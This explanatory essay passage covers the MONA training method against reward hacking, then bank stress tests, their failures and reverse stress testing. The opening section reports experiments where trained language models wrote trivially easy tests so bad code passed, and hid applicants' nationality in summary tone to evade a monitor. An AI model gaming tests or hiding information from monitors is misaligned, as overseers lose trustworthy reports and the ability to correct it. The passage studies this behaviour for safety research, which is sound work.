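A developer can also use forecasts as the reward during training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed this to stop AI systems from learning *reward hacks*, which are ways of earning a high reward that the developer would not want. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive later in the episode. Under MONA, the reward for each step is

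immediate reward + overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later

The overseer may be a person or another AI system, and must make the estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to work.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned rewards for writing correct tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that bad programs could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. Another training method, MONA, used the same rewards for each step but gave the test-writing step no credit for the program's later success. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

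In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected them using only the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. The model with ordinary training learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality rarely flagged the summaries. The MONA model did not learn to do this, and scored about as well as was possible without using nationality.

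The trick returned when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on results. They had a fixed copy of the model finish each application, instead of asking for a forecast, and rewarded the summary according to the resulting decision. The agent learned to influence the copy through the summary's tone. Approving a tail-risk strategy based on trial runs would also bring back the problem of clean records.

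None of these experiments involved a rare disaster. In the earlier example, the overseer would rank the safe policy above the exposed one only if they put the chance of disaster above 0.33%. The true chance is 1%, so an estimate of half that would still lead to the right choice, but an overseer who has not thought of the disaster would always approve the exposed policy.

In that case MONA could perform worse than ordinary training. An agent that sells crash insurance receives the premium immediately. If the crash comes several steps later, ordinary training counts the loss against the sale, but MONA does not, so only the overseer's forecast discourages the sale. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about what an action will do, and that MONA does not prevent reward hacks that take only one step. A coding agent, for instance, may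 put a customer's data at risk in one step by skipping a backup.

MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer does not understand. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer who rewarded only moves that looked good in advance would probably have discouraged it. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, except perhaps where developers could not tolerate even a low rate of hidden failures.

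## Supervisory stress tests of banks and what they have missed

A stress test calculates what a particular bad scenario would do to a bank. The scenario can include a disaster that appears nowhere in the bank's own results, and nobody has to estimate how likely it is. Working out how much cash AIG would need if mortgage securities lost a third of their value would have been a simple stress test. The US Federal Reserve has tested the largest American banks every year since 2011, and it uses the results to set how much capital each bank must have.

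A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The Fed's main measure is the common equity tier 1 ratio, or capital ratio for short. It is the bank's common equity divided by its assets, with safer assets counting for less.

### How the 2026 test worked

The Fed first writes a scenario, which for 2026 was a severe global recession with heavy stress in property and corporate debt markets. The Federal Reserve (2026) published the main figures alongside the previous year's.

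| | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Up 5.9 points to 10% | Up 5.5 points to 10% |
| Economic output | −7.8% | −4.6% |
| House prices | −33% | −30% |
| Commercial property prices | −30% | −39% |
| Share prices | −50% | −58% |
| Three-month Treasury rate | Down 4.3 points to 0.1% | Down 3.6 points to 0.1% |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | Down 3.3 points to 1.0% | Down 1.8 points to 2.3% |

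Unemployment reaches 10% in both scenarios, so the shock is larger when unemployment starts lower. This helps keep the test from getting easier in good times.

The Fed then uses its own models and data reported by the banks to estimate the losses the scenario would cause. The loss on a group of loans is roughly the share of borrowers who default, multiplied by the fraction of each debt the bank fails to recover and by the amount owed. For example, if 20% of business loans defaulted and the bank lost 45 cents of each dollar owed, it would lose 9% of the total. The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) projects an overall loss rate of 9% for business loans, compared with 1.5% for ordinary mortgages and 17.1% for credit cards. Credit cards account for $203 billion of the $625 billion in projected loan losses.

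Ten banks with large trading or custody businesses also face a sudden market shock, the default of a major trading partner, or both. The Fed applied these to the positions the banks held on 17 October 2025, and the losses came to $37 billion. The total for the 32 banks, including these losses and those on securities and some other items, is $708 billion.

Banks also go on earning money during a recession, so the Fed projects their income over the same nine quarters.

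| Projection for all 32 banks over nine quarters | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Net interest income | 1,270 |
| Fees and other income | 995 |
| Expenses | −1,546 |
| Income before losses | 719 |
| Provisions for loan losses | −635 |
| Losses on trading, securities and other items | −83 |
| Profit before tax | 1 |

Provisions are slightly larger than the loan losses because banks must also keep reserves against loans that may go bad later.

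Each bank's profits and losses change its capital, and therefore its capital ratio, from quarter to quarter. For all the banks together, the ratio falls from 12.8% to 11.2% in the fourth quarter and recovers to 12.7% by the ninth. Their risk-weighted assets are about $12.6 trillion, so the fall of 1.6 percentage points represents about $200 billion of capital.

A bank passes if its capital ratio stays above 4.5% throughout the scenario. All 32 banks passed, and the lowest ratio was 6.7%, at First Citizens. The total obscures large differences between banks, 17 of which lose money over the scenario's nine quarters. Risk.net's *Eleven US banks end DFAST at key capital lows* (2026) reports that eleven were still at their lowest ratio when the scenario ended. A longer scenario might have pushed some of those ratios lower.

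In the final step, the Fed normally turns the result into a *stress capital buffer*, extra capital that the bank must hold in ordinary times. The buffer equals the fall in the bank's ratio plus a year of planned dividends as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. According to Particle News' *Fed sets final bank by bank capital requirements effective Oct 1*, the buffer is at least 2.5%, and the full requirement is the buffer plus the 4.5% minimum and, for the largest banks, a surcharge.

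Citigroup's ratio falls by 2.9 points in the 2026 test. If its planned dividends were 0.4% of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer would be 3.3% and its requirement 7.8% before the surcharge. Bank of America's ratio falls by 1.5 points, so with similar dividends its buffer would be the minimum of 2.5%. A bank whose ratio drops below its full requirement faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

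The 2026 results did not change any bank's buffer, because the Federal Reserve (2026) had decided in February to keep the existing buffers until 2027 while it considered public comments on its models. Shortly after the Fed published the results in June, JPMorgan Chase announced a higher dividend and plans to buy back another $50 billion of its shares, according to ABC News' *All 32 of the nation's biggest banks clear the Fed's annual* (2026).

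### How far the result depends on income and interest rates

Losses of $708 billion would lower the banks' capital ratio by about 5.6 points if no income offset them, so the result depends heavily on the income forecast. If income before losses were 20% lower than the Fed projected, the banks would end the scenario with about $144 billion less before tax, equal to 1.1 points of their capital ratio.

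The Fed's models project more interest income in a recession for banks that have recently earned more. This may often be right, but it means the test still partly judges banks by their past results. A bank that has earned high interest by lending to risky borrowers gets a higher projected income in the recession. The loss models would have to account for the extra risk to cancel this advantage.

The fall of 1.6 points was smaller than in other recent tests, even though projected loan losses had grown. The Fed partly credits strong recent earnings and the scenario's higher interest rates, both of which raised projected income. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* (2026) attributes the good result to the interest rates and reports no improvement in loan quality. The two tests are also hard to compare because they covered different groups of banks, 22 in 2025 and 32 in 2026.

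The Fed tests each bank's capital against the same recession but leaves out the damage that failing banks would do to one another. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, argues in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that this gap is a reason to choose cautious models. The test also doesn't measure whether a bank could find enough cash if depositors withdrew their money.

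### The first test, in 2009

US regulators first used a stress test during the financial crisis, when investors doubted that the largest banks could survive. Barr, who was then at the Treasury, recalls in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that the test was an improvised attempt to restore confidence.

The regulators tested 19 institutions against a two-year recession and published each one's results in May 2009. They projected losses of about $600 billion and told ten of the institutions to raise a total of about $75 billion. The Treasury had promised to supply any capital the ten couldn't raise from investors, but only the car lender GMAC needed its help.

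The scenario was not especially severe. It assumed average unemployment of 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010, and the actual averages were 9.3% and 9.6%. Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino of the New York Fed found in 2010 that investors had already largely worked out which banks were short of capital, but learned the size of the shortfalls from the results.

Better Markets (2025), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, says that banks and regulators both consider the early tests a great success because they restored confidence. It is hard to say how much the tests contributed to the recovery, since the government was also lending to banks and guaranteeing their debts. A published shortfall was probably less frightening when everyone knew that the Treasury would cover it.

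The banks' capital ratio then rose from 5.5% in early 2009 to 12.5% for the 34 companies in the 2017 test, according to figures cited by Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee. In her *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026), Fed governor Lisa Cook credits stress testing with making large banks more resilient. International rules also began to require more capital in those years, so the tests don't account for the whole increase.

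### Institutions that failed despite the tests

A stress test can fail because it leaves out a bank or a kind of risk. It can also fail because its scenario is too mild, its model underestimates the losses, or its data about what the bank owns is inaccurate.

| Institution | Result | What followed | What went wrong with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Met the test's capital requirement until 2008 | Government takeover, September 2008 | Scenario and model |
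| Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland | Passed, July 2010 | Irish rescue, November 2010 | Data and scope |
| Dexia | Passed, July 2011 | Break-up, October 2011 | Scope and scenario |
| Banco Popular | Ratio of 6.6% after stress, July 2016 | Sale for €1, June 2017 | Scope and data |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Never took the Fed's test | Run and closure, March 2023 | Scope, scenario and capital rules |

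Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought mortgages from lenders and guaranteed them against default. A 1992 law ordered their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to set their capital requirements with a stress test. The law based the test's loan losses on the worst that any sizeable region of the country had experienced. That history included no nationwide fall in house prices, just as the Mexican exchange-rate data before 1976 included no devaluation.

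Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen studied the test's model of 30-year fixed-rate mortgages in a 2015 paper. They found that OFHEO had never updated the model's equations or parameters while the rule was in force, and that its scenario for house prices was too mild. Each mistake alone caused the test to underestimate losses significantly. The two companies eventually took about $187 billion from the Treasury.

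In July 2010, European supervisors tested 91 banks. Seven failed, with a combined shortfall of only €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed, but four months later Ireland agreed to an international rescue of €85 billion, largely because of its banks. In March 2011 the Irish central bank ran its own test and found that the two banks needed €18.5 billion. An outside firm it had hired to examine their loans expected much larger losses on them.

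The economy had worsened in the meantime, which explains some of the difference between the two tests. But the European test had relied too much on the banks' own assessments of their property loans. It also didn't cover how they would replace deposits and other funding that left the country. Anglo Irish Bank, which had made some of the worst property loans, wasn't included in the European test.

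Dexia, a Franco-Belgian lender to local governments, passed the next European test with a capital ratio of 10.4% after stress, above the required 5%. Three months later Belgium, France and Luxembourg had to break it up and guarantee up to €90 billion of its borrowing. Dexia had financed long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing, and lenders stopped renewing it. The test did not simulate a loss of funding. It also assumed only limited losses on government bonds, and the capital ratio treated most of those bonds as risk-free.

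The 2016 European stress test had no pass mark, but Spain's Banco Popular had one of the weaker results, a capital ratio of 6.6%, which was some warning. In June 2017 depositors withdrew so much money that the European Central Bank declared the bank failing, and Santander bought it for €1. Popular's accounts had also overstated the value of its property loans. A valuation for the authorities put the bank's worth at between minus €2 billion and minus €8.2 billion, though its best case was more favourable. A stress test that relies on such accounts starts with too high a figure for the bank's capital.

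The Irish banks, Dexia and Popular all ran short of funding, which a capital test does not measure. Regulators now have separate rules on how much cash and easily sold assets a bank must keep. Capital still matters in a run, because depositors are more likely to leave when they doubt that a bank can absorb its losses.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits mainly from technology companies and invested much of the money in long-term government and mortgage bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, those bonds lost value. At the end of the year, SVB had about $15 billion of unrealised losses on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity, and total equity of about $16 billion. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion. They had asked for another $100 billion by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank.

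SVB had never taken the Fed's stress test. After Congress loosened the rules in 2018, the Fed decided to test banks of that size only every other year, and the transition rules set SVB's first test for 2024. Better Markets (2024) cites SVB's collapse as proof that the looser rules let dangerous banks escape stronger oversight. In *The Fed's Stress Test 100% Pass Rate*, the same group says that the testing process missed the risks at SVB, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, and it puts the cost of rescuing them at $40 billion. Signature and First Republic weren't covered by the Fed's test because they had no holding company for the Fed to supervise.

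Testing SVB earlier would probably not have helped. In the Fed's 2022 scenario, the short-term Treasury rate stayed near zero and the ten-year rate fell to 0.75%. Rates usually fall in a recession, which makes bonds more valuable. The ten-year rate actually rose that year, from about 1.5% to 3.9%.

Suppose a bank has $16 billion of capital and $100 billion of bonds whose value changes by about 6% for each percentage point that interest rates move.

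| Change in interest rates | Approximate change in the value of the bonds |
|---|---|
| Rise of 2.4 points, as in 2022 | −$14.4 billion |
| Fall of 1.8 points, as in the Fed's 2026 scenario | +$10.8 billion |

The bank would lose 90% of its capital in the first case and look safer than before in the second.

Even a scenario with rising rates might not have lowered SVB's capital ratio, because banks leave unrealised losses out of capital if they plan to hold the bonds to maturity. Banks in SVB's size category could also leave out unrealised losses on bonds they were willing to sell, and they still can, according to a footnote in the Fed's 2026 results. SVB's ratio at the end of 2022 was about 12%, almost the same as the 12.1% that the Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* (2026) give for the banks in the 2026 test. Outsiders could nevertheless find the losses in SVB's published accounts.

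To catch this risk, the Fed would have needed to test SVB, include a sharp rise in interest rates, count the losses on all its bonds, and ask what would happen if depositors noticed the losses and withdrew their money. The 2026 test covers more banks than the previous year's, but rates still fall in its scenario, so unrealised gains on bonds add to the capital of the banks that have to count them.

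### Why stress tests miss crises

In a 2012 paper, Claudio Borio, Mathias Drehmann and Kostas Tsatsaronis of the Bank for International Settlements examined why stress tests of whole banking systems had given no warning of the 2007–2009 crisis. They argued that these tests are poor at detecting danger in good times and can make it worse by reassuring people.

Stress tests can underestimate losses partly because banks look strongest near the end of a boom. Few borrowers are defaulting, property prices are high and banks' profits are good. A model that starts from those figures and applies a shock of ordinary historical size will project modest losses. Borio and his colleagues think that crises usually come from a normal-sized shock to a system that has become fragile, so even a correct forecast of the shock would not be enough to predict the losses.

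Most models also assume that losses grow roughly in proportion to the shock. But in a crisis, banks cut lending and sell assets, which lowers prices and causes losses at other banks. Those banks then do the same. LTCM's losses in 1998 grew in a similar way when many investors were selling the same assets. A model fitted to calm years has little data on how strong this effect can be.

Borio and his colleagues were more favourable towards stress tests run during a crisis, as in 2009. By then nobody needs persuading that a disaster is possible, and the test can help decide which banks need capital and how much. Before a crisis, supervisors have to imagine the right disaster and persuade others to take it seriously, although they may be as prone to disaster myopia as the bankers. A reverse stress test starts from the bank's failure, so the scenario doesn't have to be chosen in advance.

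The evidence for the loss models is better in Europe. Thomas Philippon, Pierre Pessarossi and Boubacar Camara compared banks' actual losses with those the European tests implied for the economic conditions that followed. They reported in 2017 that the projections were informative and correct on average, but tended to underestimate losses in countries whose banks were already weak, where an underestimate does the most harm. A model that is right on average about ordinary loan losses can also still miss a run on a bank such as Dexia.

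Stress tests may become less informative as they become routine. In a 2015 paper, Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala compared the Fed's published results and found that banks' projected losses in the 2013 test were almost perfectly correlated with those in the 2014 test, partly because the biggest banks have the biggest losses every year. But Glasserman and Tangirala also found surprisingly high correlations between different scenarios in the same test, and concluded that more varied scenarios would reveal more about the banks.

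Investors still seem to learn something from stress test results. Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner reported in 2017 that banks' share prices moved more than usual and trading was heavier when the Fed published the results. The effects were larger for riskier and more indebted banks.

### Whether banks reduce risk or only fit the test

A test that sets capital requirements gives banks a reason to avoid whatever it penalises. Viral Acharya, Allen Berger and Raluca Roman found in 2018 that tested banks had cut lending, particularly to riskier borrowers. Kristle Cortés and colleagues found in 2020 that the banks most affected by the tests had moved small-business lending out of risky areas and charged more for small loans.

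These findings suggest that the tests made banks safer, but some of the risk may have moved to banks outside the test. Cortés and colleagues found that total small-business lending did not fall, and that smaller banks gained market share in the places the tested banks had served.

Other studies found that banks adjusted their figures for the test. Marcia Cornett and colleagues reported in 2020 that tested banks' capital ratios rose more than those of other banks in the quarter from which the Fed takes its starting figures, then fell back. A bank that does this takes the test with more capital than it normally has.

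The 2026 test used capital ratios from the end of 2025. The combined ratio of the tested banks was 12.8% then and 12.4% three months later, its largest quarterly fall since early 2022. Window dressing would produce a fall like this, but the ratio had already been falling for a year, and banks may have returned more money to shareholders. One quarter of data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

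European banks can also influence their results, because they calculate their own losses under rules that supervisors set. Friederike Niepmann and Viktors Stebunovs compared the 2014 and 2016 tests and found that changes in the banks' models had smoothed the results. The changes reduced projected losses most at the banks where the new scenario would otherwise have raised them most. Share prices rose more at banks where model changes reduced losses more. Niepmann and Stebunovs think this was because investors expected lower capital requirements, not because the loans seemed safer.

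### The dispute over disclosure

American banks had long complained that they couldn't see how the Fed calculated their losses in its stress tests. In December 2024 the Fed promised to revise the tests, and the same month industry groups sued for more openness and a say in the rules. The Fed's Board adopted its reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026, as Campbell reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026).

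The Fed will now ask for public comments every year on its scenarios and on significant changes to its models. From 2028 it will base a bank's buffer on the average of its last two annual results if the bank took part in both years. Banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. According to a Chinese news report by Bao (2026), *Fed Passes Stress Test Reform by 6 to 1*, the Fed expects year-to-year changes in capital requirements to shrink by about half, without a material effect on their overall level.

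A simple calculation gives the same figure. Let x1, x2 and x3 be a bank's results in three successive years. Without averaging, the latest change in its requirement is x3 − x2. With averaging, it is

(x3 + x2)/2 − (x2 + x1)/2 = (x3 − x1)/2

If results vary randomly around a steady level, averaging each year's result with the previous year's halves the typical change from year to year. In the third year, the average changes by half the gap between that year's result and the first year's, and that gap is typically as large as the one between the third year and the second. But averaging also delays the response to a real increase in risk. If a bank's projected fall in capital rises from 3 points to 5 and stays there, its buffer reflects only half of the increase in the first year.

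Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, defended the proposals mainly on grounds of fair procedure. RegReport's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment, citing need for transparency* (2025) quotes her as saying that capital requirements should not escape "meaningful public scrutiny" and that regulated firms deserve clear rules. She acknowledged that threats of litigation had prompted the changes but also cited large swings in the results and the lack of an appeals process, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms, argues that the law on agency rulemaking requires the Fed to seek public comment.

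Banks' associations also said that openness would make the test more accurate and help banks plan their capital. Outside experts may find model mistakes that Fed staff have missed. The 2026 result also partly supports the complaint about swings, because part of the change from 2025 came from the interest rates that the Fed happened to choose.

Barr cast the only vote against the reforms, warning that they would significantly weaken the test and therefore the banks. He had set out his objections in detail a year earlier, when the Fed proposed the reforms. One was that banks would use the published models to choose assets whose risks the models underestimate.

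Suppose a bank has $50 billion in each of two kinds of loan, and both would lose 10% in a severe recession. The Fed's model projects losses of 6% on the first kind and 14% on the second. The two errors cancel, so the total projected loss of $10 billion is right. But if the bank knows the model's loss rates, it can move the whole $100 billion into the first kind. Its projected loss then drops to $6 billion, while its true loss is still $10 billion. If it expanded those loans to $167 billion, its projected loss would return to $10 billion, but its true loss would be almost $17 billion.

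The 2026 results point to a possible opening of this kind. Ten banks have exactly the same projected loss rate on credit cards, 17.4%. If the Fed's model applies a standard rate to them, a bank that knew this could accept riskier customers at higher interest rates without raising its projected loss rate.

Barr also fears a "model monoculture", in which many banks would buy the same favoured assets and rely on the Fed's models instead of developing their own. If one bank exploits an error in those models, it might be the only one to lose money, but if most large banks exploit it, they would suffer unexpected losses together.

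Barr also objects that public comment could push the models' loss estimates only downward, since banks complain when a model overstates their losses and keep quiet when it understates them. Suppose a model's projected loss rate is one percentage point too high for five kinds of loan and one point too low for five others of equal size. If the Fed corrects only the first five, the average projected loss rate ends up half a point too low. Campaign groups and academics can point out the other errors, but they have less money at stake and fewer staff to look for them.

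The first year of public comment gives a little evidence for this. According to a Federal Reserve staff memo, the final 2026 scenarios had milder market shocks to certain securities and commodities than the Fed had proposed. The scenarios were otherwise much the same, and one round of changes does not establish a pattern.

Barr calculated that some of the model changes proposed in October 2025 would have raised banks' projected capital ratios by about 1 percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, equivalent to about $115 billion of capital. The Fed said in its proposal that a new income model would largely offset this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income model would use estimates from the banking industry, which would have reason to make them optimistic. When the Board approved the reforms in September, it asked for more comments on how to model income other than interest.

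OFHEO's stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac is the closest precedent for a fully public test. OFHEO published its model as a formal regulation and then left it unchanged while the mortgage market changed. Barr expects the same of the Fed's models, warning that public review will make them "ossify". The comparison is imperfect because Congress had dictated much of OFHEO's scenario, while the Fed will still write a new one every year. But the Fed must now consult the public before significantly changing a model, which will slow its response to new kinds of risk.

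Cook supported keeping the buffers unchanged until 2027, although she accepted that publishing the scenarios early could encourage banks to adjust their balance sheets. According to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, she thought the unchanged buffers reduced that danger for 2026 and urged the Fed to add exploratory scenarios covering a wider range of shocks. Barr voted against the decision, objecting in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026) that it left banks with buffers that did not reflect their current risks.

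Orrick's *Fed's Barr calls for preserving 'dynamism' and 'credibility' in bank stress testing* (2025) reports that Barr would prefer to separate the test from capital requirements. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at Better Markets, similarly wants supervisors to use stress tests to find weaknesses and make banks correct them. Banks would then gain less by fitting their balance sheets to the test, and the Fed could test banks against a sharp rise in interest rates or a run on deposits without changing their dividends.

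The Fed would also lose an automatic penalty for a bad result, so supervisors would have to persuade or order each bank to reduce its risk. The Fed's own review of SVB's collapse found that supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but had not done enough to make it fix them quickly.

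## Working backwards from failure: reverse stress tests and automated search

An ordinary stress test calculates the loss from a given bad scenario. In a *reverse stress test*, the tester first decides what would count as failure, then looks for the most plausible events that would cause it. This takes one step for Lo's fictional put-selling fund, because the fund depends on a single number, the level of the S&P 500.

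A bank's survival depends on hundreds of variables, and very many combinations of their values could ruin it. The tester therefore needs a way to decide which combination is the most plausible.

### The most plausible way to lose a given amount

Suppose a bank has $140 million of capital. It loses $1 million for every 1% fall in share prices and $4 million for every 1% fall in property prices. If *x* and *y* are the two falls in per cent, the bank fails when

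x + 4y ≥ 140

Suppose also that yearly changes average zero, with a standard deviation of 20% for shares and 10% for property, and that the correlation between them is 0.5. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a scenario is from normal conditions. It counts standard deviations, as for a single variable, but treats a move that fits the usual correlations as less extreme than one that goes against them. With *u* = x/20, *v* = y/10 and correlation ρ,

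distance² = (u² − 2ρuv + v²) / (1 − ρ²)

All five scenarios below cost exactly $140 million. The last column assumes a normal distribution.

| Fall in shares | Fall in property | Distance | Likelihood relative to the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | 4.04 | 0.9% |
| 20% | 30% | 3.06 | 31% |
| 40% | 25% | 2.65 | 100% |
| 60% | 20% | 3.06 | 31% |
| 80% | 15% | 4.04 | 0.9% |

There is no need to find the best row by trial and error. Glasserman, Kang and Kang (2013), in *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood*, give the general solution. Let *z* be the list of changes in the risk factors, μ their averages, Σ their covariance matrix and *c* the loss per unit of each change. The problem is to minimise

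(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ), subject to cᵀz ≥ L

and the answer is

z* = μ + Σc × (L − cᵀμ) / (cᵀΣc)

In the example, the variances are 400 and 100 and the covariance is 100, so Σc is (800, 500) and cᵀΣc is 2,800. Multiplying (800, 500) by 140/2,800 gives falls of 40% and 25%. Each factor moves in proportion to its covariance with the total loss, so the answer can include a large move in something the bank doesn't own.

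Under the normal distribution, the distance of 2.65 also implies a chance of failure of about 1 in 250 per year. That figure depends heavily on the correlation between shares and property. If a tester used data from calm years in which the two seemed unrelated, the most likely failure scenario would be a 28% fall in both, and the chance of failure would appear to be about 1 in 1,100. LTCM made this kind of mistake in its models.

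### What a hand-picked scenario can miss

A tester can instead fix how plausible a scenario must be and search for the largest loss. In the example, a 53% fall in shares combined with the 13% fall in property that the correlation predicts is also 2.65 standard deviations from normal. The bank would lose $106 million, so a tester who chose that scenario would conclude that the bank survives.

Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, compared a hand-picked scenario with the worst equally distant ones on model portfolios of 100 loans worth €1 million in total. The borrowers earned euros, but in some portfolios they owed Swiss francs. The hand-picked scenario was a 3% fall in economic output, 5.42 standard deviations from normal in their model. It lowered the expected profit on franc loans to the riskier borrowers from €16,001 to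 €15,950. The worst scenario equally far from normal turned the expected profit into a loss of €98,101, more than the €80,000 of capital that regulators required. For similar loans in euros, the worst scenario was only slightly worse than the hand-picked one.

The danger in the franc loans was that the franc would rise, increasing what borrowers owed in euros until many defaulted. A search that stopped too soon would have missed this scenario.

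| Largest distance allowed | Worst exchange rate (francs per euro) | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | €15,400 |
| 4 | 1.31 | −€26,084 |
| 6 | 1.19 | −€136,000 |

The model's average exchange rate was about 1.53 francs per euro, so the mildest search pointed to a weaker franc. The bank earned its margin in francs, so a small rise in the franc made that margin worth more. Only a large rise caused enough defaults to outweigh the gain. Breuer and colleagues compare the bank's payoff to that of an option seller.

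The euro fell below 1.19 in the summer of 2011, less than two years after the paper appeared, even though that rate was 5.7 standard deviations from the average and so sounded practically impossible. The model covered only one year, but even with the standard deviation scaled up to two years, the move was about four standard deviations. The search had found the right danger, but the historical data made it look far too unlikely. A bank that dismissed the scenario because it was so far from the average would have ignored the most useful result.

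Summer and Breuer (2019), in *Systematic and Systemic Stress Tests*, later proposed searching over whole probability distributions and measuring each one's distance from the historical distribution by relative entropy. This distance is infinite for any distribution that allows an event the historical model treats as impossible, so the search can never return such an event.

### Estimating the scenario from past losses

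Market movements don't follow a normal distribution, so Glasserman and colleagues also developed a method that relies less on assumptions. It takes the past periods in which the portfolio lost at least a chosen amount and averages the changes in each risk factor. This average is too extreme because it includes periods with much larger losses, while the most likely scenario has a loss close to the chosen amount. For typical market data, multiplying the average by 0.80 to 0.86 corrects for this.

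They applied the method to a basket of currencies, half of it in pounds and the rest split equally between Australian dollars, euros, yen and Swiss francs. In the most likely scenario for a loss as bad as the worst 5% of months, four of the currencies fell by 4% to 6% against the US dollar and the yen rose by 1%. A rising yen is a gain for this basket, but the yen tended to rise in the months when the pound fell most. A tester who made every currency fall at once would have chosen a less plausible scenario.

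The data contained only about seven such months. In simulations with five risk factors and ten bad periods, ranges that should have contained the true answer 95% of the time did so only 25% to 31% of the time. With 50 bad periods, they did so 84% to 89% of the time. The researchers warn against relying on a single scenario, even the most likely one.

The method can't be used on a record with no losses as large as the threshold. *Extreme value techniques for stress scenario selection under elliptical symmetry and beyond* (Zhou and Nolde, 2025) extends it with extreme value theory to cope with sparse data, but the extended method still extrapolates from ordinary bad periods. When Glasserman and colleagues ranked American financial companies by how far their shares fell on the market's worst days between June 2006 and June 2007, AIG came only 100th. Its share price on those days gave little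 sign of what its collateral agreements would cost the following year.

### Reverse stress tests in bank regulation

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, wanted banks to look for such weaknesses themselves. In December 2009 it announced a reverse stress testing requirement and gave firms 12 months to prepare, according to Langton's *FSA introduces reverse stress testing requirement* (2009). The original rule, which survives in the PRA's *Reverse stress testing* (2010), required banks, insurers and the larger investment firms to test their business plans "to failure" and to reduce the risk of failure if it was unacceptably high.

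The rule defined failure as the point when the market loses confidence in a firm and the firm can no longer do business, which may happen well before it runs out of money. That definition would have fit Dexia and Silicon Valley Bank, whose capital ratios looked healthy until the banks lost their funding.

The FSA's *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011) answers firms' many questions about the tests. A scenario counted only if the firm would still fail after its managers had done everything currently in their power. Firms could rank scenarios by likelihood without putting a probability on any of them. They could include failure from excessive caution, if competitors would take their business. The results would not directly set a firm's capital requirement, although they might affect it indirectly by exposing poor management. Firms therefore had less reason to manipulate the results than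 in the Federal Reserve's test, but also less reason to take the exercise seriously.

European supervisors adopted guidelines on stress testing in 2010 that included reverse tests. The European Banking Authority's *Final Report on Guidelines on Institutions' Stress Testing* (2018) describes a review that found only a few national authorities required these tests, often only for recovery plans, which set out how a bank would rescue itself in a crisis. The 2018 guidelines replaced the earlier ones and gave more detail on how to run a reverse test.

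In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) took over the rule with nearly the same wording. A new version of the PRA's guidance for banks, *The Internal Capital Adequacy Assessment Process (ICAAP)* (2015), takes effect in January 2027 and keeps a chapter on reverse stress testing. The PRA (2026) also issued separate guidance for small domestic banks.

### The European exercise of 2026

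The European Central Bank's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) describes the largest recent exercise, in which 110 banks each designed a geopolitical crisis that would lower their capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points. About a fifth chose a larger fall. The scenarios included wars, trade disruption, sanctions and cyberattacks.

A fall of 3 percentage points is a serious loss but not a failure, since a bank that started at 15% would still have 12%. The ECB chose the figure because it was somewhat above the typical fall in earlier European banking crises. The exercise therefore reversed the usual order of a stress test, but only for losses about as severe as those banks had already experienced.

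Some banks needed shocks far outside the historical range to lose even that much. The ECB points out that such a bank could be safe, or its models could respond too weakly to shocks. The size of the shock alone can't show which is true, so a bank with poor models would look safest.

The banks were least convincing on funding. The liquidity coverage ratio compares cash and easily sold assets with the money likely to leave in a month of stress, and the minimum is 100%. The banks' median ratio fell only from 186% to 163%. Several banks projected no meaningful strain on their funding even after losing a large part of their capital. Past failures suggest that depositors and lenders would withdraw their money sooner than the banks projected.

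Many banks also planned to limit the damage in the same ways: 59% would cut or suspend dividends, half would reduce or stop new lending, and 40% would sell portfolios of assets. Each plan might work for one bank, but if 40% of them tried to sell at once, prices would fall and the sales would raise less than planned.

The ECB said its supervisors would follow up on each bank's weaknesses and that poor work could affect a bank's capital requirement. There is little evidence that reverse stress tests have changed banks' decisions. The British and European documents describe how banks should run the tests and how well they ran them. They do not identify a bank that cut an exposure or raised capital as a result, or compare the later losses of banks that ran good tests with those of banks that didn't.

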